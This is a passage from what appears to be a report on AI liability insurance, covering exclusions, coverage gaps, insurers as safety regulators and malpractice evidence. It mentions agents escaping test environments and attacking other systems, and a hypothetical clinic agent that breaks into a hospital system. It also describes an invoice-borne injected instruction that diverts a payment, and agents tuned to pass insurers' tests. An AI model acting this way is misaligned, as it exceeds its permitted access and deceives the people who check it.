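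She would probably get nothing under Berkley's wording, because the claim arises out of her use of AI. This table changes the facts slightly to show how much more the broad clause excludes.

| What happened | Narrow clause | Berkley's clause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out the relief and she skimmed the return | Insurer probably pays | Insurer probably refuses |
| The agent filed the return without showing her | Insurer refuses | Insurer refuses |
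| She left the relief out of her instructions, and the agent followed them | Insurer pays if she approved the return | Insurer can argue for refusal |
| She did everything by hand, but the client alleges that AI did it | Insurer pays | Insurer can argue for refusal |

The third row depends on the phrase "arising out of". If the clause said "caused by", the insurer would have to show that the AI caused the loss, and here the accountant caused it. "Arising out of" can require only a connection, and the agent prepared the return that she got wrong. Some insurers use even broader wording. Dubose and Van Houten (2026) warn in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* about clauses that exclude claims "in any way involving" generative AI. An insurer might try to use that wording even if the agent had only corrected the spelling in her covering letter.

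The important word in the fourth row is "alleged". The client's lawyer may mention AI to make the accountant sound lazy, which would give her insurer a reason not to pay the client.

Courts may not let insurers go this far, and Policyholder Pulse lists the arguments available in American law. Judges read exclusions narrowly, and some have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. The accountant could argue that she would have skimmed a junior's work just as carelessly. That argument is good in the third row but weaker in the first, where the agent made the omission. If the client also sues over a state return the accountant prepared by hand, the insurer generally has to defend the whole lawsuit. A court may also refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it removes most of the cover she paid for, and this argument will get stronger as AI becomes part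 of nearly everything an accountant does.

The same lawyers suggest looking for an older policy with no AI exclusion. This should help a builder whose general liability policy covers injuries that happened during the policy year, but it won't help most professionals, because their policies are claims-made and depend on when the claim arrives.

### Sub-limits

Some insurers cover AI losses only up to a sub-limit, which is a small part of the policy's full limit. CSIS finds these sub-limits in cyber and errors and omissions policies. If the accountant has a $1 million policy with a $50,000 sub-limit for AI, her insurer pays $50,000 of the client's $200,000 and she pays $150,000. If her defence costs also count towards the sub-limit, and her lawyer charges $30,000, only $20,000 of the insurer's money is left for the client.

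She is still better off than with an exclusion, because she has a lawyer and some money to offer in a settlement. But a sub-limit is easier to overlook. She could truthfully tell a client that her policy covers AI and has a limit of $1 million, without realising that the full $1 million isn't available for AI claims.

### The study that found most AI risk in silent cover

According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026), *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 study by Trout and colleagues, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent cover, meaning that it sits in conventional policies not designed for them. The exposure was concentrated in cyber, D&O, general liability and technology errors and omissions policies.

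It is unclear how this figure was calculated. The study's abstract gives neither the figure nor a method, and describes the exposure only as "largely unpriced". A precise estimate would depend on how much risk from agents each kind of policy carries, which insurers have hardly begun to measure. Still, almost any method would give a high figure, because there are so few specialist AI policies. If agents create $1 billion of expected losses a year and specialist policies cover $50 million of that, the other 95% falls outside those policies. Some of it would be uninsured, and an estimate that ignored this would overstate silent cover.

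AIUC, which led the study, gains customers if businesses distrust their ordinary policies. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the co-authors. Both companies also benefit from a larger insurance market, because customers with good cover are more willing to buy AI agents and less likely to press the developer to accept liability.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a more transparent approach in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They listed 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss and 26 insurance products, lines and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately judged whether the insurer covered the loss, excluded it, left cover unclear or had taken no public position. The paper found that insurers were offering specialist products for some types of AI risk and excluding others. Silent cover remained mainly where AI was used to cause a familiar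 kind of loss, such as fraud.

They relied on public material and counted a risk as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. The contract may cover less, so they treat their count of covered risks as an upper bound.

### Between the policies

Even without an AI exclusion, each of a firm's insurers may say that another insurer should cover the loss. Tego calls this a "stack gap", and its chief executive gave the example of a hospital's triage tool. Professionals Insurance Online's *AI Risk Is Creating New Questions for Professional Cover* extends the warning to accountants, engineers and other advisers, and adds that a product liability policy may not make clear whether an AI model is a product.

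The accountant's wrong return would probably not fall into this gap, because the client is complaining about her professional work. She would have more trouble if her agent also paid clients' tax bills, and a criminal hid an instruction in an emailed invoice that led the agent to send him $80,000. Her professional insurer might call this theft. Her cyber insurer might say nobody broke into her network, because the agent used access she had given it. If she had crime insurance, that insurer might say the payment was voluntary. Rosanes describes the same problem after criminals used deepfake video calls to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. A claim for a loss like that could involve crime, cyber and social-engineering cover, with a likely dispute over whether the transfer was voluntary.

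She loses the full $80,000 only if all three insurers are right. More likely, at least one is wrong, but she has to find out which, and suing all three could cost more than she would recover. It would be cheaper to check the policies against each other before a loss.

A Geneva Association chart used by CSIS sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gaps in coverage, because a business needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss, and some policies aren't expected to cover some losses, such as D&O policies for bodily injury. When the Association published the chart in October 2025, both general and product liability policies still covered bodily injury from AI defects. ISO's endorsements now let insurers remove that coverage.

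### When an agent breaks into another system

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Nobody reported damage, but cyber insurers had to consider what they would have owed if there had been any. Their policies usually pay only if there is a security event, such as a hacker's attack or an employee's theft of data.

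Suppose a clinic's AI agent is trying to get a missing blood test result. The hospital's system refuses access, so the agent finds a security flaw, gets in and copies 3,000 patients' records. To the hospital, this looks like an ordinary attack, because an outsider entered without permission. Its cyber insurer should pay for the clean-up unless the policy requires the attacker to be a person.

The clinic's position is harder because, when the hospital sues it, the clinic's insurer could say that nobody attacked the clinic and that the software did what the clinic had set it to do. But nobody at the clinic chose to break in, so it would be unfair to treat the break-in as deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder. The agent is more like an employee who goes too far, since it exceeded both the job and the access the clinic gave it. If the clinic had given it far more access than the job needed,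 the insurer could fairly object.

The agent might also harm the company that uses it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and there may be no unauthorised access at the start. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, says cases with no conventional attacker are the harder ones.

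In August cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident that began with AI, and its head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said it was developing new cover. But Verisk's Jenny Soubra reported talk of exclusions for cases where a single model fails at many companies at once. Some insurers may also decide that an expensive decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. The clinic's claim could then depend on whether the agent was designed to persist in finding a blood test.

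Cyber insurers have a stronger commercial reason to cover AI than general liability insurers do. Customers buy cyber policies because they fear what technology might do, and would see little point in a policy that excluded the newest technology. Even so, Regulation Tomorrow reports that some cyber policies now contain AI sub-limits and exclusions.

### Does "uninsurable" mean "prohibited"?

Companies that can cover their own losses can go ahead with an activity that insurers exclude, so CSIS's claim that an uninsured activity is effectively prohibited does not hold for them. Microsoft, Meta and Google, for example, already cover some of their cyber and platform risks through captives, which are subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure itself.

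Running an agent without insurance can be too risky for a small practice even when it would save money on average. Suppose an agent would save an accounting firm $40,000 a year but brings a 1 in 200 chance each year of an uninsured $2 million claim. The expected cost of claims is $10,000 a year, so the firm gains $30,000 a year on average. A large firm would accept that risk, but two partners who would lose their homes if the claim came might not, since they would face about a 5% chance of ruin over ten years.

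AI use has not stopped. In a survey of American contractors by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% reported a measurable effect from AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Insurers filed thousands of exclusions for contractors' policies over roughly the same period. This is limited evidence against CSIS, because many of those contractors probably had no exclusion yet, or had one and didn't know. The effect of exclusions on AI use will be clearer once insurers start refusing claims.

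Client contracts are the strongest part of CSIS's case, since a customer can reject an uninsured supplier even if the supplier's owners would accept the risk. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* advises builders to check whether their contracts with project owners assume general liability cover that an AI exclusion has removed. If so, a builder may be in breach of contract before anything goes wrong. When insurers removed hacking from general liability policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. For AI, however, Rosanes reports that no admitted insurer (one whose forms and prices state regulators oversee) yet sells contractors a replacement for the cover they lose, so they must turn to specialist insurers.

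Some firms will be able to bargain, but a two-partner firm will usually have to take the standard policy or find another insurer. Haynes Boone's lawyers tell policyholders that these exclusions may be negotiable, and McMullin expects some insurers to win customers by charging for AI cover instead of excluding it. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, has also spoken against broad exclusions, saying they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

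The broadest exclusions may not discourage the use of AI much. Under the narrow clause, the accountant can keep her cover by approving each return before the agent files it. Under Berkley's exclusion, she could give up her agent and still lose cover because a client's bookkeeper used one. If avoiding AI doesn't protect her, she may as well keep the agent, which saves her $40,000.

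## Under what conditions should insurance reduce harm?

An insurer that covers an AI agent can demand safeguards in return, but the cover also gives the policyholder less reason to be careful. Scholars disagree about which effect is usually larger, and they debated the same question about insurance for cars, factories and houses long before anyone insured an AI agent.

### The case for insurers as regulators

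In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) make the best-known argument for insurers as regulators. They start from the point that a regulator has to know how people behave and which precautions are worth their cost. Government inspectors often see only a small sample of an industry's activity, and courts learn only what the two sides tell them. An insurer already collects this information to set its prices, and it loses money if those prices are wrong.

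Once a customer has paid the year's premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have spent on any claim that doesn't happen, which gives it a reason to prevent claims. Competition adds to this incentive, because an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers can be more flexible than governments. An insurer can offer a discount for sprinklers, so that owners who can install them cheaply do so and the rest pay higher premiums, while a government usually has to decide whether every building must have them. Insurers also turn vague legal standards, such as reasonable care, into specific instructions.

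One example is Lojack, a transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, but the owner who buys it gets nothing for protecting the neighbours. An insurer that covers many cars in the area benefits, and insurers often take 20% off the premium for a car that has one. Car insurers also pay for an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

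The evidence from workplaces is more mixed. Employers' premiums for workers' compensation depend partly on past injuries among their workers, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this made larger firms safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed a great deal over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the fall insurance caused.

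Ben-Shahar and Logue don't claim that insurers always do better than governments. They accept that an insurer's interests sometimes differ from society's.

### The sceptics' reply

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this argument expects too much of insurers. Their main objection is that insurance should be compared with having no insurance at all. Suppose a clinic would injure 10 patients a year without insurance and 14 with it, because cover makes the staff careless. The insurer then adds inspections and a deductible, and the number falls to 11. It has prevented three of the four extra injuries that its cover caused, but patients would be safer than without insurance only if the number fell below 10.

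Trout reports that they make the same point about deductibles. A clinic that pays the first £25,000 of each claim is uninsured for that £25,000. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour. He may be right, but it is hard to see how a deductible alone could make a clinic more careful than it would be with no insurance.

The sceptics also doubt that insurers have the information, incentive and market power that the optimistic argument requires. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses cyber insurance to explain why AI insurers may lack all three.

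Companies rarely had to report cyberattacks, so insurers did not know how common the attacks were. Insurers sent out long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether the company had set it up properly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry. A company that spent more on security often got no discount, so it had little reason to spend the money.

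Insurers could have made better checks, but customers and brokers disliked them. If one insurer wants to inspect a company's systems and another only wants a form filled in, the company can choose the second. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to reward the insurer that finds a good precaution. It does when customers can see that the precaution will save them money, but otherwise it rewards the insurer that asks the least of them.

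A liability insurer pays for successful claims, not for injuries, so it can save money either by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers cyber insurers provide after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because a claimant could use the record in court. This may save the insurer money, but it keeps people from learning how to prevent the next attack.

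Avraham and Porat (2023) suggest in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers have a reason to work together to keep risks high. Each insurer gains if its own customers have fewer losses this year, but the industry would have nothing to sell in a world without risk. Car insurers' lobbying for airbags is a good counterexample, and the theory seems a poor guide to AI, where insurers worry more about too much risk than too little.

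Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. He also thinks AI is easier to examine than some earlier technologies, because testers can cheaply attack a live system, which they couldn't do with a nuclear reactor.

He adds that even a crude premium can reduce risk if it rises with use. A clinic that pays $2.86 per consultation, however carefully it runs its agent, still has a reason to hold fewer AI consultations. But this is a poor substitute for rewarding clinics that run their agents carefully, because if the agent is safer than the doctors it replaces, fewer AI consultations could mean more injuries.

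### A precaution the firm won't buy

Not all uninsured firms are fairly careful, although the sceptics' baseline assumes they are. For example, a firm with $10 million might have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. It could spend $200,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance to 0.5%.

The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $200,000 and cuts the expected loss from $1 million to $500,000. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss falls only from $100,000 to $50,000, and it won't spend $200,000 on the precaution. The other $450,000 of the benefit goes to people whom the firm could not have fully compensated.

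This is the judgment-proof problem. (Strictly, the firm saves $51,000, because money it spends on the precaution is no longer there for victims to claim. This effect matters little when accidents are rare.)

Now suppose the firm buys full cover from an insurer that can see whether it has taken the precaution. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, the premium is $1 million without the precaution and $500,000 with it. The firm therefore takes the socially worthwhile precaution, spending $200,000 to save $500,000. The insurer doesn't have to price the precaution accurately, because any discount above $200,000 makes it worth taking.

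If the insurer can't observe the precaution, it charges the same premium either way, so the firm saves nothing by taking it. If the precaution had cost only $30,000, an uninsured firm would have bought it to save $50,000, but the insured firm would not. Insurance can therefore make a firm safer or more dangerous than it would be uninsured, depending on what the insurer can observe.

The policy limit matters too. With a $20 million limit, the firm has $30 million at stake, made up of $10 million of its own and the insurer's $20 million, which the firm pays for through its premium. Halving the risk saves the firm $150,000, still less than the precaution costs. The firm will take the precaution only if the limit exceeds $30 million, and the largest specialist AI policies offer $25 million to $50 million.

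The firm would not buy any of this cover voluntarily, because its expected loss without insurance is $100,000 a year, while full cover and the precaution together cost $700,000. Someone else, such as a licensing body, a hospital or a large client, has to require it to buy the policy.

### Trout's model

Trout generalises this example. He imagines uninsured firms that are rational, well informed and able to pay for all the harm they do, under courts that work as intended. These firms already take every precaution worth its cost, so insurance can't improve their care and might reduce it. Real firms fall short of this ideal for reasons Trout calls "distortions". Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. The larger the distortions were beforehand, the more the insurer can reduce harm.

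Competition, like a lack of assets, distorts a company's incentives to invest in safety. Safety research costs money upfront and rivals can copy the results, so a company racing for customers may get a better return from making its product more capable. Its insurer has no stake in which competitor wins and considers only the losses it may have to pay.

Overconfidence is a third condition. People tend to neglect rare disasters, and the founders of start-ups are unusually optimistic. Trout adds that in a race to launch, the winner may be whoever most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more practice with rare losses. He reports that in the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report's estimate was once in 20,000. The insurers' figure was roughly right. But this is one case, and Trout also finds that insurers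 did badly with risks they had not thought of, such as terrorism before 2001.

Distortions can also offset each other. If the owners of the $10 million firm expect it to be worth $60 million, a disaster would cost them $60 million, and halving the risk would save them $300,000. They would buy the $200,000 precaution even without insurance. But if the firm will run out of money next year unless it grows quickly, they may decide they can't afford the precaution.

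Trout was surprised to find that he thought the race for market share distorts the largest AI developers' behaviour more than judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full. The biggest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that insurers could cover. But a few large claims could bankrupt a small company that sells medical consultations.

He sees less room for insurers to help where the victims are customers, since customers can avoid a product with a bad reputation. Patients are customers, so this seems to count against using insurance to make medical agents safer. But the argument is weaker when customers can't judge safety, and a patient whom an agent has wrongly reassured may never learn of the mistake. Insurers therefore probably have more room to improve the safety of medical agents than that of most products.

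For insurance to reduce harm, the law has to make somebody pay for that harm. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a California working group's draft report on AI, argues that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. The Institute for Law & AI published the response, but not as its own position. If a patient can't prove negligence after a missed heart attack, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to prevent the next one. Trout prefers clear, strict liability for large accidents because it leaves insurers less to gain from legal tactics.

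Trout's model organises the question but doesn't forecast outcomes. He doesn't estimate how large the effects are, so two people could accept the model and still disagree about a particular clinic. The pollution studies he cites fit the model fairly well. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made firms less careful, while cover for large, rare accidents seems to have made them safer.

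Trout's article lists AIUC as his affiliation. According to the article, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and AIUC did not fund it. Trout has since said that he finished the work before joining AIUC. He was already a consultant to the company when he wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist. AIUC benefits when people believe that insurance makes AI safer, but the article doesn't always favour the company. For example, Trout sees little reason for the state to intervene in the market for smaller accidents to customers, where AIUC sells its policies.

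### A solo doctor

A doctor who works alone and uses an agent to draft prescriptions already has strong reasons to be careful. She could lose her reputation and perhaps her licence over a serious mistake, and insurance doesn't protect either. An insurer therefore has less to correct than it would at a struggling start-up, though she may still trust the agent too much.

Her insurer could learn how she works from the software's logs, which might show how long she kept each draft open. But if she pays $10,000 a year for cover and a proper review of her logs costs $2,000, the insurer can't afford one every year. Trout finds that insurers generally put much less effort into small customers for this reason.

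Pricing from her claims record won't work either. Suppose she would face a claim once in 20 years on average if she skimmed the drafts, and once in 40 if she read them. The chance of going ten years without a claim is 61% in the first case and 78% in the second, so a clean record over that period is only weak evidence that she reads the drafts.

Doctors might volunteer their logs if an insurer offered them a discount. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer once monitored. If an insurer instead imposed strict checks on everyone, some doctors would move to a competitor that didn't.

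Research is easier for an insurer to pay for than close supervision. An insurer with 50,000 solo doctors could spend $1 million, or $20 per doctor, on finding out which drafts most need a careful reading. It could then ask software companies to make doctors open those drafts before signing. Rivals could copy the rule, but the insurer might accept that at such a low cost. Cover for solo doctors is therefore more likely to reduce harm through simple rules built into the software than through close supervision.

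### A hospital group

A hospital group is much easier to insure well. Suppose its agent holds two million consultations a year, and five in every million lead to a claim averaging $400,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $4 million, so it can easily afford $200,000 for inspectors to read transcripts and check whether patients with chest pain reach a doctor.

The insurer can also learn from the group's record. If a new check halved the group's claims, the insurer would expect 15 over three years instead of 30, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. It could then reward the group with a lower premium based on the group's own results. Late claims would delay this assessment, but the group would still be there to receive the discount.

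Keeping the customer is harder, because other insurers want a $4 million account and the group's broker can threaten to move it if the inspectors ask for too much. But large companies often buy insurance partly for the advice, so the group may welcome demands that come with useful advice.

But the hospital group needs an insurer's discipline less than the solo doctor or the start-up does. It can pay most claims from its own money, employs its own safety staff, and benefits from its own research at every hospital it runs. If it buys cover with a small deductible, it has less reason to be careful, and the insurer may spend much of its effort restoring the care the group would have taken without insurance. The insurer can still add knowledge of other hospitals' mistakes.

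### An AI company that sells consultations

A start-up that sells AI consultations directly to patients could gain the most from a good insurer. It may have $10 million in the bank, several competitors and a founder who is sure the agent works, so all three of Trout's main distortions apply.

An insurer can monitor a medical AI agent more closely than a doctor's practice, because every consultation passes through one system. The insurer can read the transcripts and test the agent before launch and after each update. The company still knows its model better than the insurer, and could tune the agent to pass the tests. Past claims are little help in setting the premium, so any discount has to depend on test results and visible safeguards, such as a rule that refers patients with chest pain to a doctor.

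Few insurers offer specialist AI cover, so a company that needs proof of insurance to win contracts can't easily go elsewhere. That gives the insurer some power to raise standards for now, but it may not use that power. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little, both to win customers and to collect data on losses. An insurer trying to grow quickly is unlikely to turn away a promising start-up over a missing safeguard.

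The cost of research is the hardest problem. Suppose a $3 million study would produce a better rule for recognising heart attacks, and the rule would prevent $1 million of claims a year at each of ten companies. An insurer that covers one of them saves $1 million before the policy comes up for renewal. By then rival insurers can require the same rule and charge $1 million less, without having paid for the study. The first insurer has to match their price, so it never recovers the other $2 million. An insurer that covered eight of the ten would recover the whole cost in under five months.

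Liability doesn't fully solve this, because it gives each company a reason to prevent its own accidents but not to pay for knowledge that its competitors will use. The Institute for Law & AI has published a similar argument about AI safety research in general. Trout proposes concentrating the insurance in a single specialist body, ideally one that the AI companies own together.

Even a skilled insurer can do little to reduce harm if the policy is too small. A start-up with few assets tends to buy the least cover its customers accept. If a hospital that refers patients to the start-up asks only for a $1 million policy, the insurer has little reason to pay for tests, and the start-up has little to gain from passing them. The hospital could strengthen both incentives by requiring a larger policy.

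## What has insurance done to safety in medicine, cybersecurity and policing?

The most encouraging evidence that insurers can make dangerous work safer comes from anaesthesia. A patient under general anaesthetic who stops getting oxygen can suffer brain damage within minutes. Until the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists varied widely in how they watched for a loss of oxygen. Two newer devices could detect the problem early. A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe or the gullet.

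### Anaesthesia

*Malpractice Insurance Carrier Provides Premium Incentive for Simulation-Based Training* (McCarthy and Cooper, 2007), published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes how CRICO, a malpractice insurer owned by the Harvard medical community, responded to high and rising claims against its anaesthetists. CRICO's head of loss control, James Holzer, asked the heads of anaesthesia at Harvard's main teaching hospitals to bring the claims down. They set up a committee, which read the old claims and wrote the specialty's first practice standards. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) also traces the review of past accidents to the insurer's questions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards in 1986, and nearly every anaesthetist in the country came to follow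 them.

Insurers' files helped provide evidence for the new devices. Since 1984, the ASA's Closed Claims Project has collected claims that insurers have closed. In *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), breathing problems accounted for 522 of 1,541 claims. Of those 522 patients, 85% died or suffered brain damage, and the reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most of the injuries. In an earlier study of the files, *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers judged that the two devices together might have prevented 93% of the preventable accidents.

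No single hospital had enough accidents to reveal this pattern. But the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes an accident look easier to prevent than it was. The files also leave out every patient who was unharmed, so reviewers can't calculate an injury rate from them. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Closed Claims* warns readers about such limits.

It is harder to show that the standards reduced injuries. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, found only two studies good enough to include in their review. One counted 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in more than a million operations at nine Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Only one of these accidents happened after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985. If the operations were spread evenly over the years and the standards had no effect, about three of the 11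 would have fallen in the later period, and chance would produce one or none about one time in six.

The other study was a randomised trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 surgical patients. Doctors who had the device detected more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients were no less likely to die in hospital or have complications afterwards. The trial is good evidence that oximetry makes little difference to ordinary patients, but it was far too small to contradict the claims reviewers about the rare disasters that worried the insurers. At Harvard's rate of 11 accidents per million operations, about a quarter of one accident would be expected among that many patients, so the trial could not have detected the benefit even if oximetry prevented every accident.

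Islam and Auerbach cite estimates that anaesthesia killed about 5,000 people a year in the United States in the 1970s and half that number in the 1980s. But the second estimate dates from 1985, a year before the national standards, so something other than those standards must already have been reducing deaths. Some doctors credit better training and safer drugs.

### Discounts for monitoring

Insurers also offered anaesthetists discounts for using the new devices. In 1987 a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts, the Joint Underwriting Association, agreed to take 15% or 20% off the premium of any anaesthetist who followed the monitoring standards. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reports that the insurer also moved participants into cheaper risk classes as claims fell. An occurrence policy cost $24,268 before discounts in July 1988, and two years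 later a participant paid about $13,800.

The insurer had been receiving six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received six more in the second half of 1987, none of them against anaesthetists who had joined the scheme. From January 1988 to February 1990 it received only two, one of which it blamed on faulty equipment. The old rate would have produced at least 13 in that period.

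That fall is too large to be luck, but it may have come too soon for the scheme to explain all of it. Malpractice claims often arrive a year or more after the injury, so many of those due in 1988 would have concerned operations before the scheme began. Anaesthetists had probably started to monitor patients more closely before they could get a discount for it, and those who joined first may already have been the most careful.

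Comparing other insurers' approaches helps a little to show what the discounts contributed. Insurers in Texas, Kansas and Wisconsin offered discounts of up to 25%. Louisiana's doctor-owned insurer made oximeters compulsory. Colorado's insurer published guidelines but did not require anaesthetists to follow them or reward those who did, and its claims also fell.

The threat of losing cover may have mattered more than premium discounts. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*, anaesthetists in California realised they would have to help control their own losses to "remain an insurable specialty". Their insurer was writing the American Society of Anesthesiologists' standards into its policy.

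Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, gave most of the credit to the doctors. He wrote that the improvement would not have happened without the ASA and the safety foundation, though he admitted saying this "without benefit of scientific analysis". By then Harvard's anaesthetists were paying half of what their 1985 risk class would have cost. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, reported smaller premium cuts at a national insurer, St. Paul. Lower premiums are good evidence that claims became cheaper, but not that insurers were the reason. Insurers seem to deserve credit for asking the question and opening their files, but rather less for the fall in deaths.

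### Training for births

In 2001 CRICO began to charge anaesthetists 6% less if they had practised emergencies on a simulator. It raised the discount to 19% in 2007, after its actuaries compared those who had trained with the few who had not. Anyone who still avoided the course by then was unusual, so the comparison may have exaggerated the benefit of training. The American College of Surgeons later reported the discount as 63%.

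Obstetricians had been able to get a 10% discount for similar training since about 2004. CRICO received about one obstetric claim for every 1,500 births, but its average payment was more than $1.2 million. Even if only a third of claims ended in a payment, a doctor who delivers 150 babies a year would cost CRICO an average of about $40,000 a year. A half-day course that cut that by a tenth would save $4,000.

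In *Association of Simulation Training With Rates of Medical Malpractice Claims Among Obstetrician-Gynecologists* (2021), Adam Schaffer and colleagues compared malpractice claims before and after simulation training for 292 obstetrician-gynecologists. All had the same insurer and had attended at least one session between 2002 and 2019. Healio's *OB/GYNs face fewer malpractice claims after attending training simulation* (2021) reported a significant fall in claims, and the American College of Surgeons puts the fall at about half.

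Halving claims is a large effect for such a short course, and training may not have caused all of it. The study compared the same doctors before and after the course, so the measured effect would include anything else that reduced claims over those years. Some doctors may have signed up because they had just been sued, and most of them would have had fewer claims afterwards even without the course. Parents can also sue years after a birth, so recent births may have produced fewer claims because less time had passed.

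The wider evidence is thin. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* reviewed programmes meant to reduce obstetric lawsuits and found only 14 documents that evaluated one. Some of the programmes seemed to reduce both claims and injuries, but they ranged from caps on compensation to no-fault schemes, so together they don't show how insurers affect safety.

CRICO is also unusual among insurers because the institutions it covers own it. That makes them unlikely to leave when it asks for more training, and it keeps the savings from what it learns.

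### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve care?

Most malpractice research examines whether doctors take more care when patients can sue more easily or win more money. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 such studies and found little sign that they do. Among 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with the risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found one. In obstetrics, nine studies found no association and seven found limited evidence of one.

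Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, accept this answer but point out weaknesses in the studies. More than half measured the risk of a lawsuit by the number or cost of claims, or by premiums. Careless doctors attract more claims, so a hospital with many lawsuits may have bad results because its doctors are careless. That could hide any benefit from the fear of being sued. Studies of changes in the law avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know their state's law, so they may not respond when it changes.

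The clinical standard that malpractice law sets may affect the quality of care more than the size of damages does. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found some evidence that care improved when states held doctors to a higher standard, but no evidence that it got worse when states capped damages.

Few of the studies could compare doctors who face lawsuits with doctors who face none, but the American military makes that comparison possible. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their dependents can sue in both places. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these rules to estimate what doctors do when they can't be sued.

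Suppose, using invented figures, that treatment costs 10% less on a base than off it for active-duty patients and 5% less for dependents. Military hospitals may simply be cheaper, which would explain the 5% difference for dependents. The other 5% applies only to active-duty patients, who can't sue over treatment on a base, so it is probably due to the doctors' immunity. Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when hospitals on bases closed and patients had to go elsewhere.

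With both methods, immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, but did not consider the matter settled. The result may not hold outside the military, because military doctors are more often on salary than others and their active-duty patients are healthier than average.

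*Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, which used the same military rules, found the opposite effect in childbirth, where immunity led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment. Fear of lawsuits evidently doesn't always make doctors treat patients more intensively.

These studies show how insured doctors respond to more or less liability, not the effect of insurance itself, because nearly all the civilian doctors in them presumably had cover. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to compare similar doctors who face the same lawsuits with and without insurance, but few doctors are uninsured where the state or the hospital makes cover compulsory. In the military, the federal government is normally liable for its doctors' mistakes, so the difference in testing can't be due to their premiums. It suggests that doctors dislike being sued even when someone else pays.

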